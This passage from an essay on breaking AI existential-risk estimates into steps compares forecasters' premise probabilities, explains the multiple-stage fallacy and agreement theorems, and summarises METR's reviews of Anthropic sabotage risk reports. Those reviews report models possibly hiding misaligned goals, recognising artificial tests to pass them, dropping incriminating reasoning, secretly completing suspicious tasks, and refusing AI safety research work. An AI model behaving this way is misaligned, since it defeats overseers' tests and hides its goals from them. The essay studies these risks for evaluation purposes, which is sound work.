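The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, which are that the systems would be feasible, that people would want to build them, and that the safe versions would be much harder to build. They gave a lower probability to the fourth, high-impact failures, and the differences nearly cancel out. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 13.5% chance of a trillion dollars of damage on Carlsmith's numbers and 10.4% on the superforecasters'.

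Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most on disempowerment. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that damage on that scale would grow into a permanent loss of human power, and the superforecasters gave 5%. On a log scale, this premise accounts for 65% of the gap between the products of their estimates, which are 5.1% and 0.2%. High-impact failures account for 30% and the final premise for 27%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the superforecasters gave higher estimates than Carlsmith on the first three premises, whose shares total −22%.

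Replacing Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment with the superforecasters' 5% would lower his total to about 0.6%, and the reverse swap would raise their product to about 1.7%. In the 2026 FRI medians, the superforecasters similarly thought serious damage from AI was at least as likely as the experts did, but thought mass death was less likely. So the superforecasters seem to be skeptical mostly about whether large harms would escalate.

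The final premise is that, once humanity has permanently lost power, the future would be much worse as a result. Carlsmith gave this 95% and the superforecasters 40%. This disagreement differs from the earlier ones because better forecasts about AI would do little to resolve it. Carlsmith regards the remaining question as largely a matter of ethics.

### Pairs of reviewers

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers happen to have the same totals as the invented pair. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, gave 0.4%, and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda gave 9%. Half of the gap between them comes from alignment difficulty, which Garfinkel put at 15% and Nanda at 70%. Garfinkel thought it plausible that developers would find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Timelines account for another 25% of the gap, disempowerment for 24%, the last premise for 9%, and high-impact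 failures for 7%.

The incentives step has a share of −15%. Garfinkel thought strong incentives 80% likely and Nanda only 50%, even though Nanda's total was more than twenty times as high. If Garfinkel persuaded Nanda on this point, Nanda's total would rise from 9% to about 14%, further from Garfinkel's. When two people disagree in opposite directions at different steps, a productive discussion of one step can widen the gap between their totals.

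Carlsmith's total is more than 200,000 times Thorstad's. Thorstad's probabilities for two premises, alignment difficulty (0.1%) and disempowerment (0.5%), account for 84% of that gap on a log scale. His 2026 paper is relevant to the first premise. Concern about power-seeking usually draws on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of this thesis and that its leading defenses don't establish one.

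If he lost that argument completely and adopted Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, his total would rise by a factor of 400 and still be only about 0.009%. He would also have to change his mind about permanent disempowerment to get anywhere near Carlsmith's total. Someone who read only the 2026 paper could easily think the whole dispute was about instrumental convergence.

Soares wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's 5% estimate is "much too low". His own was at least 77%, but he used fewer steps, so the two estimates can't be compared premise by premise. Carlsmith's appendix, however, has a three-step version of the argument that closely matches Soares's steps. Advanced AI systems become feasible (65% for Carlsmith, 85% for Soares), safe ones are much harder to build (35% and 95%), and unsafe ones, once deployed, cause an existential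 catastrophe (20% and 95%). The last step accounts for more than half of the gap on a log scale. Soares expected governments and companies to respond so badly that they would probably fail to solve even a fairly easy alignment problem.

Log shares are less informative when a total is this high, because Soares's probability of 77% can grow by a factor of at most 1.3.

At the other extreme, some gaps are too small to be worth splitting. Rohin Shah, who writes in the Alignment Newsletter, put his own numbers into Carlsmith's chain before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had underestimated high-impact failures and 4% was closer. He attributes most of the remaining difference to being more optimistic about remedies, but calls the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. That seems right, since Carlsmith's own estimate could change by more than that from one day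 to the next.

### Equal totals can hide a disagreement

The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thought there was a 10% chance that anyone could build the systems by 2070, but a 95% chance of high-impact failures if the earlier premises held. The engineer was 90% confident that the systems would be feasible but put high-impact failures at 10%, partly because early warnings would lead people to fix the problems.

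If the engineer and Wallace both learned that the systems had become feasible, we could remove the timelines premise from each chain. The engineer's total would become about 2.5%, and Wallace's would become about 17% (treating the final premise, which he left blank, as certain). Their totals, which had been the same, would then differ by a factor of seven, even though neither had changed their mind about anything else.

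Growiec and Prettner show the same thing with their two-path formula. They choose values that reproduce the published totals of well-known people, but stress that the values are their own illustrations, not those people's views. In their "Radically Agnostic" scenario, each of the four probabilities is 50%, and the total is 19%. In "Machines of Loving Grace", transformative AI is certain to arrive and has a 30% chance of taking over. If it takes over, it has a 30% chance of being misaligned from the start and, if it isn't, a 50% chance of going wrong later. The total is 20%.

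If transformative AI arrived tomorrow without having taken over, the agnostic total would double to 37.5%. The other would stay at 19.5% because it already assumed arrival. The two scenarios also call for different precautions. Delaying transformative AI indefinitely would remove all the risk in both, but only the agnostic allows that it might never arrive even if nobody tries to stop it. A developer and a reviewer whose totals match should therefore still compare their steps, particularly if they will rely on each other's judgment about what to do.

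### When the product differs from the first figure

In the invented example, each product equals the party's original figure. Real estimates are not always so consistent. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

The easiest explanation to check is that the steps leave out a path to catastrophe. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 30%, which matches his estimate for this argument. But he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at roughly 35% to 40%. The two figures differ only because the second also covers catastrophes that this argument leaves out.

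In a group, taking medians can also create a mismatch between the overall estimate and the product of the steps. The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the six premises, but this doesn't prove that any of them was inconsistent. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% and 90% for two steps, another gives 90% and 10%, and a third gives 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%. To find where a group disagrees with someone else, it is safer to examine each member's chain of estimates before summarizing them.

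If neither explanation applies, the person has to decide which of their two numbers they believe. They may revise a step after seeing what it implies, or lower the figure they started with. They may also keep the direct figure because they distrust the chain. Kokotajlo did this, worried that splitting an argument into many stages pushes the answer down. The parties can then list the unexplained gap as a separate line in the comparison. Kokotajlo's direct figure is about 1.5 times the product of his step probabilities, and that factor is part of his disagreement with Carlsmith, even though it belongs to none of the six premises.

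## Errors that splitting into steps can introduce

Kokotajlo's worry about long chains is often justified, but splitting an argument into steps can also raise the final estimate. The errors come from the numbers people multiply and the steps they choose, not from the multiplication itself.

### Treating linked steps as independent

Suppose someone thinks each of four steps is 50% likely and multiplies the four numbers to get about 6%. If each step makes the next one more likely, the correct conditional estimates might be 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which multiply to about 25%. The person would then have understated the risk by a factor of four, even though 50% may be a fair estimate of each step taken alone.

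Steps are often linked because they share a cause. For example, there might be an even chance that today's methods for controlling AI will fail on much more capable systems, with each of four steps towards catastrophe 90% likely if they fail and 10% likely if they work. Any one step is then 50% likely overall, but the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or about 33%. The first step is strong evidence that the methods have failed, so the second is 82% likely once the first has happened. The third is 89% likely and the fourth 90% likely once all the steps before them have happened.

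A step can also make the next one less likely. Hank, a skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, expected people to try to stop AI or shut it down if it behaved in increasingly harmful ways. On that view, a visible early step makes the later ones harder. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the other three then has a 30% chance, the chance of all four is about 1.4%. Multiplying four 50% estimates would give about 6.3%, more than four times as high.

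To test for this error, we can ask for the probability of each step twice, once assuming that the earlier steps happened and once assuming that they didn't. If the answers are the same, the person either believes the steps are unrelated or hasn't taken the assumption seriously. The answers must also fit the person's unconditional estimate for that step. Someone who thinks two steps are each 50% likely, and that the second is 70% likely if the first happens, has to put the second at 30% if the first doesn't happen. If 30% looks wrong to them, one of their other numbers has to change.

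Experienced forecasters also make mistakes when they split an estimate into steps. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 conditional forecasts, 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent. For example, a person who gives an event a 10% chance, and gives catastrophe a 30% chance if the event happens, can't consistently put catastrophe below 3% overall. Checks like this catch contradictions, but they can miss estimates that are consistent and still too low.

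### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for a group of errors that make probability estimates too low when an event is split into many stages. The blogger jefftk quotes his account and replies to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). According to Yudkowsky, people multiply unconditional probabilities instead of conditional ones, and they forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. He says they also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages, which a motivated skeptic will be tempted to do.

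Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave each a 50% chance, which put the overall chance below 2% (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016, *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*). Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by what he believed at the time of writing, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump survive all the earlier ones.

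Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam make the better objection that all 17 original candidates faced hurdles of this kind. If each had to win six coin tosses, their chances would add up to only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to be nominated. Some of Silver's stages seem to apply only to Trump, as Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam acknowledge, so Silver could have replied that the other candidates had better odds. But he would then have had to explain why the leader in the polls had a chance well below the average of about 6%.

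Silver later called the forecast a big mistake and said it hadn't come from a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes a passage in which he thought 10% or 15% would have been reasonable. Six stages would have to average about 70% each to produce a total in that range. Raising each stage from 50% to 70% makes the total more than seven times as large, even though it doesn't feel like a dramatic change of mind.

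Yudkowsky also argues that people who know they should use conditional probabilities still don't adjust them enough, because imagining a surprise is different from seeing it happen. The 2023 study provides a little evidence for this. The concerned forecasters often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, but when policymakers began to pay more attention to AI risk during the study, a few of these forecasters lowered their estimates substantially. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Rosenberg and colleagues point out the inconsistency themselves. A few people in one study can't show how common the problem is.

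A preference for middling numbers can make the total too low. Someone who never goes above 90% for a single step can't give more than about 35% to a chain of ten steps or 12% to a chain of twenty, however confident they are of the outcome. To reach 90% with twenty steps, they would need to average about 99.5% per step, and few people are comfortable giving numbers like that. The same habit can also make the total too high. A person who thinks a step is practically impossible, but says 5% because 0.1% seems arrogant, makes the product 50 times larger.

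Yudkowsky's other example is jefftk's own estimate of the chance of success for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. jefftk's reply is that every number was conditional on the earlier steps having gone well, as a footnote explained, and that the only serious route from freezing to revival was to scan the brain and simulate it. Repairing the body itself had a chance of less than 0.1%. He also wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, so he was not a motivated skeptic.

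He concedes that it is very hard to imagine the earlier steps as vividly as if they had happened. He also concedes that the first version of his model had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone added up to a 75% chance of failure.

Both are right about some cases. If an outcome requires ten things and each estimate is conditional on the earlier ones, the product is correct however small it is. Revival after freezing seems to be such an outcome. Silver's stages were different, because success at one made success at the next much more likely. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam also doubt that every stage was necessary, since a candidate can do badly at one and still win.

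Some steps in a chain leading to AI catastrophe are necessary, and others are not. A dangerous AI system can't kill anyone unless somebody builds it, so that step is necessary. A chain might also include "the system deceives its testers", which isn't necessary, because a system could do enormous damage without deceiving anyone if its developers released it in a hurry. For each step, the reviewer should ask whether the catastrophe could happen without it.

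jefftk also defends splitting in general. Businesses often predict how many visitors will become customers by estimating the share who get through each stage, and he says that this works much better than guessing the final share directly. That is a reasonable point about businesses, but they can measure each stage on real visitors. Nobody can do this for the steps to an AI catastrophe, so their success tells us little about how well splitting works there.

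The reviewer can test whether the number of steps strongly affects her estimate by merging an eight-step chain into two larger steps and estimating those afresh, preferably on another day. If she gets 1% from eight steps and 10% from two, her answer depends heavily on how finely she divided the argument, and she shouldn't rely on either number until she knows why they differ.

### Routes that nobody listed

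People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts a system's possible faults into branches. The full tree for a car that fails to start had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated each branch's share of failures, and gave "all other problems" an average of 7.8%.

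Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures. The second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but their average was 14%. When Fischhoff and colleagues removed the other three named branches instead, the average should have been 61% but was 23%. People gave most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made similar mistakes, so ignorance of cars can't be the whole explanation.

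*Fault Trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when people saw it as two separate branches. Adding detail to the descriptions had only small effects.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for description A, and s(B) is the strength for the alternative, B, the judged probability of A is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Breaking A into parts, which they called unpacking, reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. This tends to increase s(A) and therefore the judged probability of A.

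In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students considered a person chosen at random from those who had died in the United States the previous year. On average, they put the chance of a natural cause at 58%, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when the researchers split it into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. The unpacked estimates add up to 126%, so unpacking can make estimates too high as well as correct for overlooked possibilities.

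Unpacking can therefore favor either side in a disagreement about AI. Listing ten scenarios for how AI might kill everyone will make extinction seem more likely, while describing a ten-step chain will make it seem less likely, because the chain lists ten points at which the catastrophe might fail to happen.

Each group in the 2023 study thought the other had left something out. Ume, a concerned participant, argued that a superintelligent system could use far more strategies than a human could think of. The skeptics listed futures that an argument going straight from powerful AI to human extinction leaves out: AI remains a tool, other AI systems keep the dangerous ones under control, humans and AI gradually merge, or civilization collapses and then recovers.

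The best person to find a missing route is someone who disagrees. Each party can list its routes to catastrophe, with an estimate for "everything else", and then ask the other to add to the list. Suppose a party gives the added routes a total of 3%. If it had put "everything else" at only 1%, either that figure was too low or 3% is too high. If it had put "everything else" at 5%, that figure should now fall to about 2%. If it stays at 5%, the party's total estimate has risen, and the party should ask whether it learned something that justifies the increase or raised the total only because the list got longer.

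### Which side has to multiply

Yael, one of the concerned participants, summarized the best arguments on each side of the 2023 study. For the skeptics, Yael wrote "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that it requires several things all to happen, and for the concerned group, "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". Three skeptics named the long chain of steps needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the concerned group.

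Another concerned participant, Teshi, called the two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure". In default-success reasoning, people list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply the probabilities and get a low chance of extinction. In default-failure reasoning, they list what must go right for humanity to survive, and the same multiplication gives a low chance of survival.

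If extinction requires four things to happen, survival requires only that one of them doesn't, so the list of requirements for extinction and the list of requirements for survival can't both be complete. Someone who uses only one list may never notice this. In default-success reasoning, they count every future that isn't on the extinction list as survival, and in default-failure reasoning, they count every future that isn't on the survival list as extinction.

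Blake and Wesley ran into this difference on a video call. Blake, a skeptic, thought the world was too complex for events to follow the concerned group's theories. Wesley, from the concerned group, asked why complexity should make anyone safer, and why humans should end up fine in 99% of the futures that nobody had predicted. Blake had already partly answered this by saying that complexity also slows things down and that 2100 is not far away. That is a reason to expect survival until 2100, but it doesn't show that the unpredicted futures are safe after that.

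Forecasters can check a stepwise estimate by estimating the opposite outcome in steps too and seeing whether the two add up to 100%. Suppose someone lists four requirements for extinction and four for survival, and gives each an 80% chance. Both products are 41%, so the total is 82%. With eight requirements on each side, both products are 17%, and about two-thirds of the probability is unaccounted for.

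Suppose the invented reviewer checks her 9% estimate for catastrophe by estimating the chance of survival. She first lists two requirements: no developer loses control of a dangerously capable system (80%) and, given that, nobody misuses one (80%). The product is 64%. Adding her 9% gives 73%, but the two estimates should total 100%.

The missing 27% consists of futures in which a system escapes control or somebody misuses it, but safeguards stop it or the harm stays below a million deaths. These futures count as survival, so neither of her two requirements was necessary for survival, and she can leave the 9% as it is. If she had found that some of the missing futures involved a million deaths, perhaps through a route that her chain left out, she would have had to raise that estimate.

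If a forecaster's probabilities of catastrophe and survival add up to more than 100%, at least one of them is too high. A total of exactly 100% is reassuring only if she estimated survival separately, rather than subtracting her probability of catastrophe from 100%. Even then, both estimates could be wrong by the same amount in opposite directions.

### When the product and the overall judgment disagree

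The direction of the mismatch suggests its cause. If the product is lower than the person's overall judgment, the likely causes are steps estimated without assuming the earlier ones, a long chain of middling numbers, an unnecessary step or a missing route. If the product is higher, the person may have forgotten that early trouble would provoke a response, counted the same future under two routes, or given a near-impossible step a much higher probability, such as 5%.

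Suppose the reviewer's first chain had given 3%, while her overall judgment was 9%. She goes back to one of the later steps, imagines reading detailed news reports that the earlier steps have happened, and raises her estimate for that step from 25% to 50%. This doubles the product to 6%. She then remembers a separate route that adds another 2%, bringing the total to 8%. The remaining difference of one percentage point is too small to worry about.

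She might keep making changes until she gets the number she wanted. To avoid this, she should write down the reason for each change before working out how it affects the result, and look just as hard for changes that would lower the total. She should also be willing to give up the 9%. If she can't find a missing route or a step she underestimated, the chain gives her reason to think her first judgment was too high.

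If a large gap remains, she should report both figures so that someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards can see how the decision would differ at 3% and 9%.

Her steps may still be useful to compare with the developer's, even if neither party trusts its own total. For example, if both have underestimated the same step by half, the ratio between their estimates for that step stays the same, and so does the step's share of the gap. If only one of them has made the error, both figures change, so the two should run the same checks before deciding which step is the crux.

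## Separating differences in evidence from differences in priors

The developer and the reviewer now know that they disagree mostly about safeguards, but they don't know why. One of them may have evidence that the other hasn't seen. They may have looked at the same evidence and drawn different conclusions. Or they may have had different expectations before looking at any of it.

### Priors plus evidence

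A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking a given body of evidence into account. A Bayes factor is how many times likelier a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For an outcome U and pieces of evidence E₁, E₂ and so on,

final log-odds of U = prior log-odds of U + log BF₁ + log BF₂ + …

where BF₁ = P(E₁|U)/P(E₁|not U). Evidence for U has a factor above 1 and a positive logarithm, and evidence against U has a factor below 1 and a negative one. Each later factor has to take the earlier evidence as known. If a second test merely repeats the first, everyone can guess how it will come out, so its factor is close to 1 and it adds almost nothing.

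Two final figures can't show which of these terms differ. The developer's 0.4% and the reviewer's 9% fit both of the following stories, and any number of others:

- Both started at 2%. The developer then found evidence about five times likelier if there will be no catastrophe, and the reviewer found evidence about five times likelier if there will be one.
- The developer started at 0.2% and the reviewer at 4.7%. Both then saw the same evidence and agreed that it doubled the odds.

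In the first story, the two parties should share their evidence. If both pieces of evidence are sound and unrelated, the two factors cancel and both parties return to about 2%. In the second story, they have no evidence left to share, so they need to discuss their priors.

So the parties have to ask each other about their priors, but "What is your prior?" is hard to answer because nobody remembers having views about AI before they had any evidence. It is easier to pick a body of evidence and ask what the estimate would be without it. The developer could ask the reviewer what her estimate would be if she knew nothing about any test of its safeguards. Her answer is her prior for that conversation, even though it depends on plenty of older evidence.

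People can also share all their evidence and still disagree about its Bayes factor. Suppose the developer thinks a safe system would pass a certain test 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, which makes a pass four times as likely if the system is safe. The reviewer thinks there is a one in four chance that an unsafe system would recognize the test and behave well, and that it would otherwise pass 20% of the time. She therefore expects an unsafe system to pass 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40% of the time, which makes a pass only twice as likely if the system is safe. They have read the same result but disagree about what AI systems can do when they suspect a test.

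### What the agreement theorems require

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their final probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Two people can make their estimates common knowledge by telling them to each other, provided they trust each other.

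Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin. Two people regard every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Each person learns less from the other's estimate if neither knows how many tosses the other made, since 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. Suppose the person at 2/3 tossed once and the person at 1/3 tossed four times and got one head. Together they have seen two heads in five tosses, which justifies an estimate of 3/7, or about 43%, but they couldn't work this out from 2/3 and 1/3 alone. Likewise, someone who hears only the developer's 0.4% can't tell whether it comes from a week of testing or two years.

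Two people who share a prior can know each other's figures and still disagree. Aumann gives an example, restated here with four cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws a card at random, and the question is whether it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is a 1, so Ann says 50%, and Ben, who knows that it isn't the 4, says one in three. Each can work out the other's figure, but Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his. For all he knows, the card is a 3, in which case Ann couldn't rule out a 4, and with a 4 Ben would be certain.

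If Ann and Ben talk, they will agree. Ben says "one in three", which tells Ann that the card isn't the 4. If it were the 3, she would now know this and her estimate would drop to zero. She says "50%" again, so Ben learns that the card is a 1 or a 2 and moves to 50% as well.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if two people share a prior and each has a finite number of possible states of information, they will reach the same probability by announcing their estimates and revising them in turn. But for any number of rounds, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last round and then agree.

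People who exchange only their probabilities may agree on a different figure from the one their pooled evidence would give. Suppose two people each look at one of two fair coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Both will keep saying 50%, although showing each other the coins would settle it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, and that with probability 1 a single exchange of probabilities leads to the figure that pooled evidence would give. Roughly speaking, different evidence nearly always leads to slightly different probabilities, so an exact figure reveals the evidence behind it. But people who discuss AI risk give round figures such as "1%" or "10%", which reveal very little of their evidence.

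Disputes about AI violate most of the assumptions behind these theorems. The parties often have different priors. They don't fully trust each other's figures, since a company has commercial reasons to give a low estimate and a campaigner may have reasons to give a high one. A reviewer may not know what tests a developer could have run, so she can't infer its evidence from its estimate. The theorems also assume that everyone updates correctly, but the forecasters in the 2023 study sometimes contradicted themselves.

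Aumann was also cautious about common priors. He credits his fellow game theorist John Harsanyi with the view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He then concedes that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other do disagree about probabilities. But he adds that they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, so their disagreement doesn't settle the question.

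A lasting disagreement between the developer and the reviewer therefore means that at least one of the assumptions is false, but it doesn't prove that either of them is irrational. The most direct thing they can check is whether either has evidence the other hasn't seen.

### The disclosure test

In a disclosure test, one party shows the other its private evidence, and they record both parties' estimates before and after. If the gap between the estimates, measured in log-odds, shrinks, the private evidence caused the part that disappeared.

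Suppose the developer has unpublished tests of its safeguards and says the results are four times as likely if the system is safe (for now, meaning that the catastrophe won't happen) as if it isn't. The developer's 0.4% already takes the tests into account, so only the reviewer's figure should change. If she accepts the factor of four, her odds of catastrophe fall from 0.0989 to 0.0247, a probability of 2.4%.

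| The reviewer's reading of the tests | Her new figure | Share of the log-odds gap that closes |
|---|---|---|
| No weight | 9% | 0% |
| Twice as likely if the system is safe | 4.7% | 22% |
| Four times as likely if the system is safe | 2.4% | 43% |
| About 25 times as likely if the system is safe | 0.4% | 100% |

The share in the third row is log 4 divided by the original gap, or 0.602/1.391, which is about 43%. The other 57% must come from something else, such as different priors or evidence that neither has mentioned. The developer can check this by working out what its estimate would have been without the tests. Multiplying its odds by four gives 1.6%, still far below the reviewer's 9%.

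If the reviewer thinks the tests justify only a factor-of-two update, her estimate moves to 4.7%, and how to interpret the tests becomes a crux. That disagreement accounts for another 22% of the original gap, and it is fairly easy to work on. If she suspects that the system recognized the tests, for example, the developer could run new ones that look more like ordinary use.

She might also suspect that the developer has shown her only its best results. Suppose a safe system passes a test 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20%. If the developer ran the test three times independently and would have reported any pass, it would have at least one to report 99% of the time for a safe system and 49% for an unsafe one, so the factor is again about two. Showing her the complete record, including failures and abandoned tests, would remedy this.

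It helps if the reviewer says in advance how far each possible result would change her estimate. If she expected it to fall to 2.4% and it fell only to 4.7%, she can then explain what disappointed her. She should also say whether she had already assumed in her starting estimate that the developer's tests went well, because if she had, lowering it again for good results would count them twice.

A factor of four affects the estimate differently when it applies to one step than when it applies to the catastrophe as a whole. Suppose the test results are four times likelier if the safeguards will hold than if they will fail, and have no bearing on the other steps. The reviewer's probability of safeguard failure then falls from 50% to 20%, and her probability of catastrophe falls from 9% to 3.6%. Applying the factor directly to the catastrophe would give 2.4%. The parties need to say which claim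 their factor applies to before they calculate.

A reviewer can also have private evidence, such as confidential warnings from the developer's staff. If she shows the developer evidence that doubles its odds, its estimate rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. Together with the full factor of four from the tests, this doubling would close 65% of the gap.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to non-public material. Neither party gave a probability of catastrophe, so we can't calculate how much any gap between their estimates narrowed. But the reviews record which objections METR dropped after learning more and which it kept.

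METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from its tests for misaligned behavior (behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions), and internal evidence about the models' autonomy. It also answered a checklist of assumptions, and METR interviewed one employee to check the answers.

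METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disagreed about how well a model could hide bad goals. Anthropic relied partly on the models' inability to conceal their reasoning in complex tasks. METR replied that keeping quiet about a motive might be simple enough to need no written reasoning.

Both sides changed their views during the review. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had revised its report. A developer also may not know what evidence it has until somebody asks. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible.

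METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) concerns Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and asked more than two dozen questions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals, mainly because the model might recognize artificial tests.

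Private correspondence settled a few smaller points. For example, METR dropped an objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become less likely to refuse work on AI safety research. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious tasks when told to. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

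METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) provides the clearest example of people reading the same evidence differently. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic took the answers as evidence that it couldn't.

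METR saw the questions and thought the survey showed very little. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 1%. Anthropic followed up with the five employees who had initially given higher answers. METR's March review said that all five then changed their answers, but later correspondence revealed that one had never directly answered the question.

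METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had privately shared other evidence that supported this conclusion, but METR also needed outside evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. So Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion with different Bayes factors, and they could easily disagree about a new model with no record of public use.

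Anthropic had the right to veto both 2026 reviews, which is a reason to give a favorable published review a little less weight. But METR was free to say that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

Other companies have begun to give similar access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared non-public information and access to their most capable internal models. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who are present during testing can see tests that nobody writes up.

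But outside review isn't yet routine. The commentator thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the company's August report and hadn't done so.

### Reference classes

If the gap remains after the parties have shared and discussed their evidence, they should compare their priors. A prior often comes from a reference class, the set of past cases that someone considers comparable.

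The rule from Aumann's coin shows how much the choice of comparison cases can matter. If something has happened k times in n cases, and every underlying rate seemed equally likely at first, the probability that it happens in the next case is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the developer compares AI with 248 new technologies and decides that none of them caused a comparable catastrophe. Its estimate is 1/250, or 0.4%. The reviewer thinks only nine of those technologies changed the world enough to resemble AI, so her estimate is 1/11, or about 9%. The entire gap could come from how many cases they count, even if they agree about what happened in each one.

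They may also disagree about what happened. If they decided that one of the nine cases was a catastrophe after all, both estimates would double. The useful questions are therefore which cases are on each list, why a particular case is missing, and whether a particular case counted as a catastrophe.

Past deaths from AI make a poor reference class. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that there have been too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe existing AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

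### Where a prior came from

A person who can't name a reference class may simply say that their prior is different. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) argues that this answer commits them to more than they may realize.

He imagines that each person once had a "pre-prior", a set of beliefs about the world and about which priors people would end up with. His condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is that learning everyone's priors should take you from your pre-prior to the prior you have. In symbols,

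qᵢ(E|p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

where qᵢ is person i's pre-prior, p₁ to p_N are the priors of all N people, and E is any event. It follows that if you think E would be just as likely had you and someone else swapped priors, your priors for E must be the same.

Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. To attribute this to different priors, each must believe that their own prior tends to match the real universe, and that the other's tends to match it only to the extent that it follows their own. They can't believe this if their priors come from genes for optimism or pessimism, because nobody inherits a gene for pessimism *because* the universe is finite.

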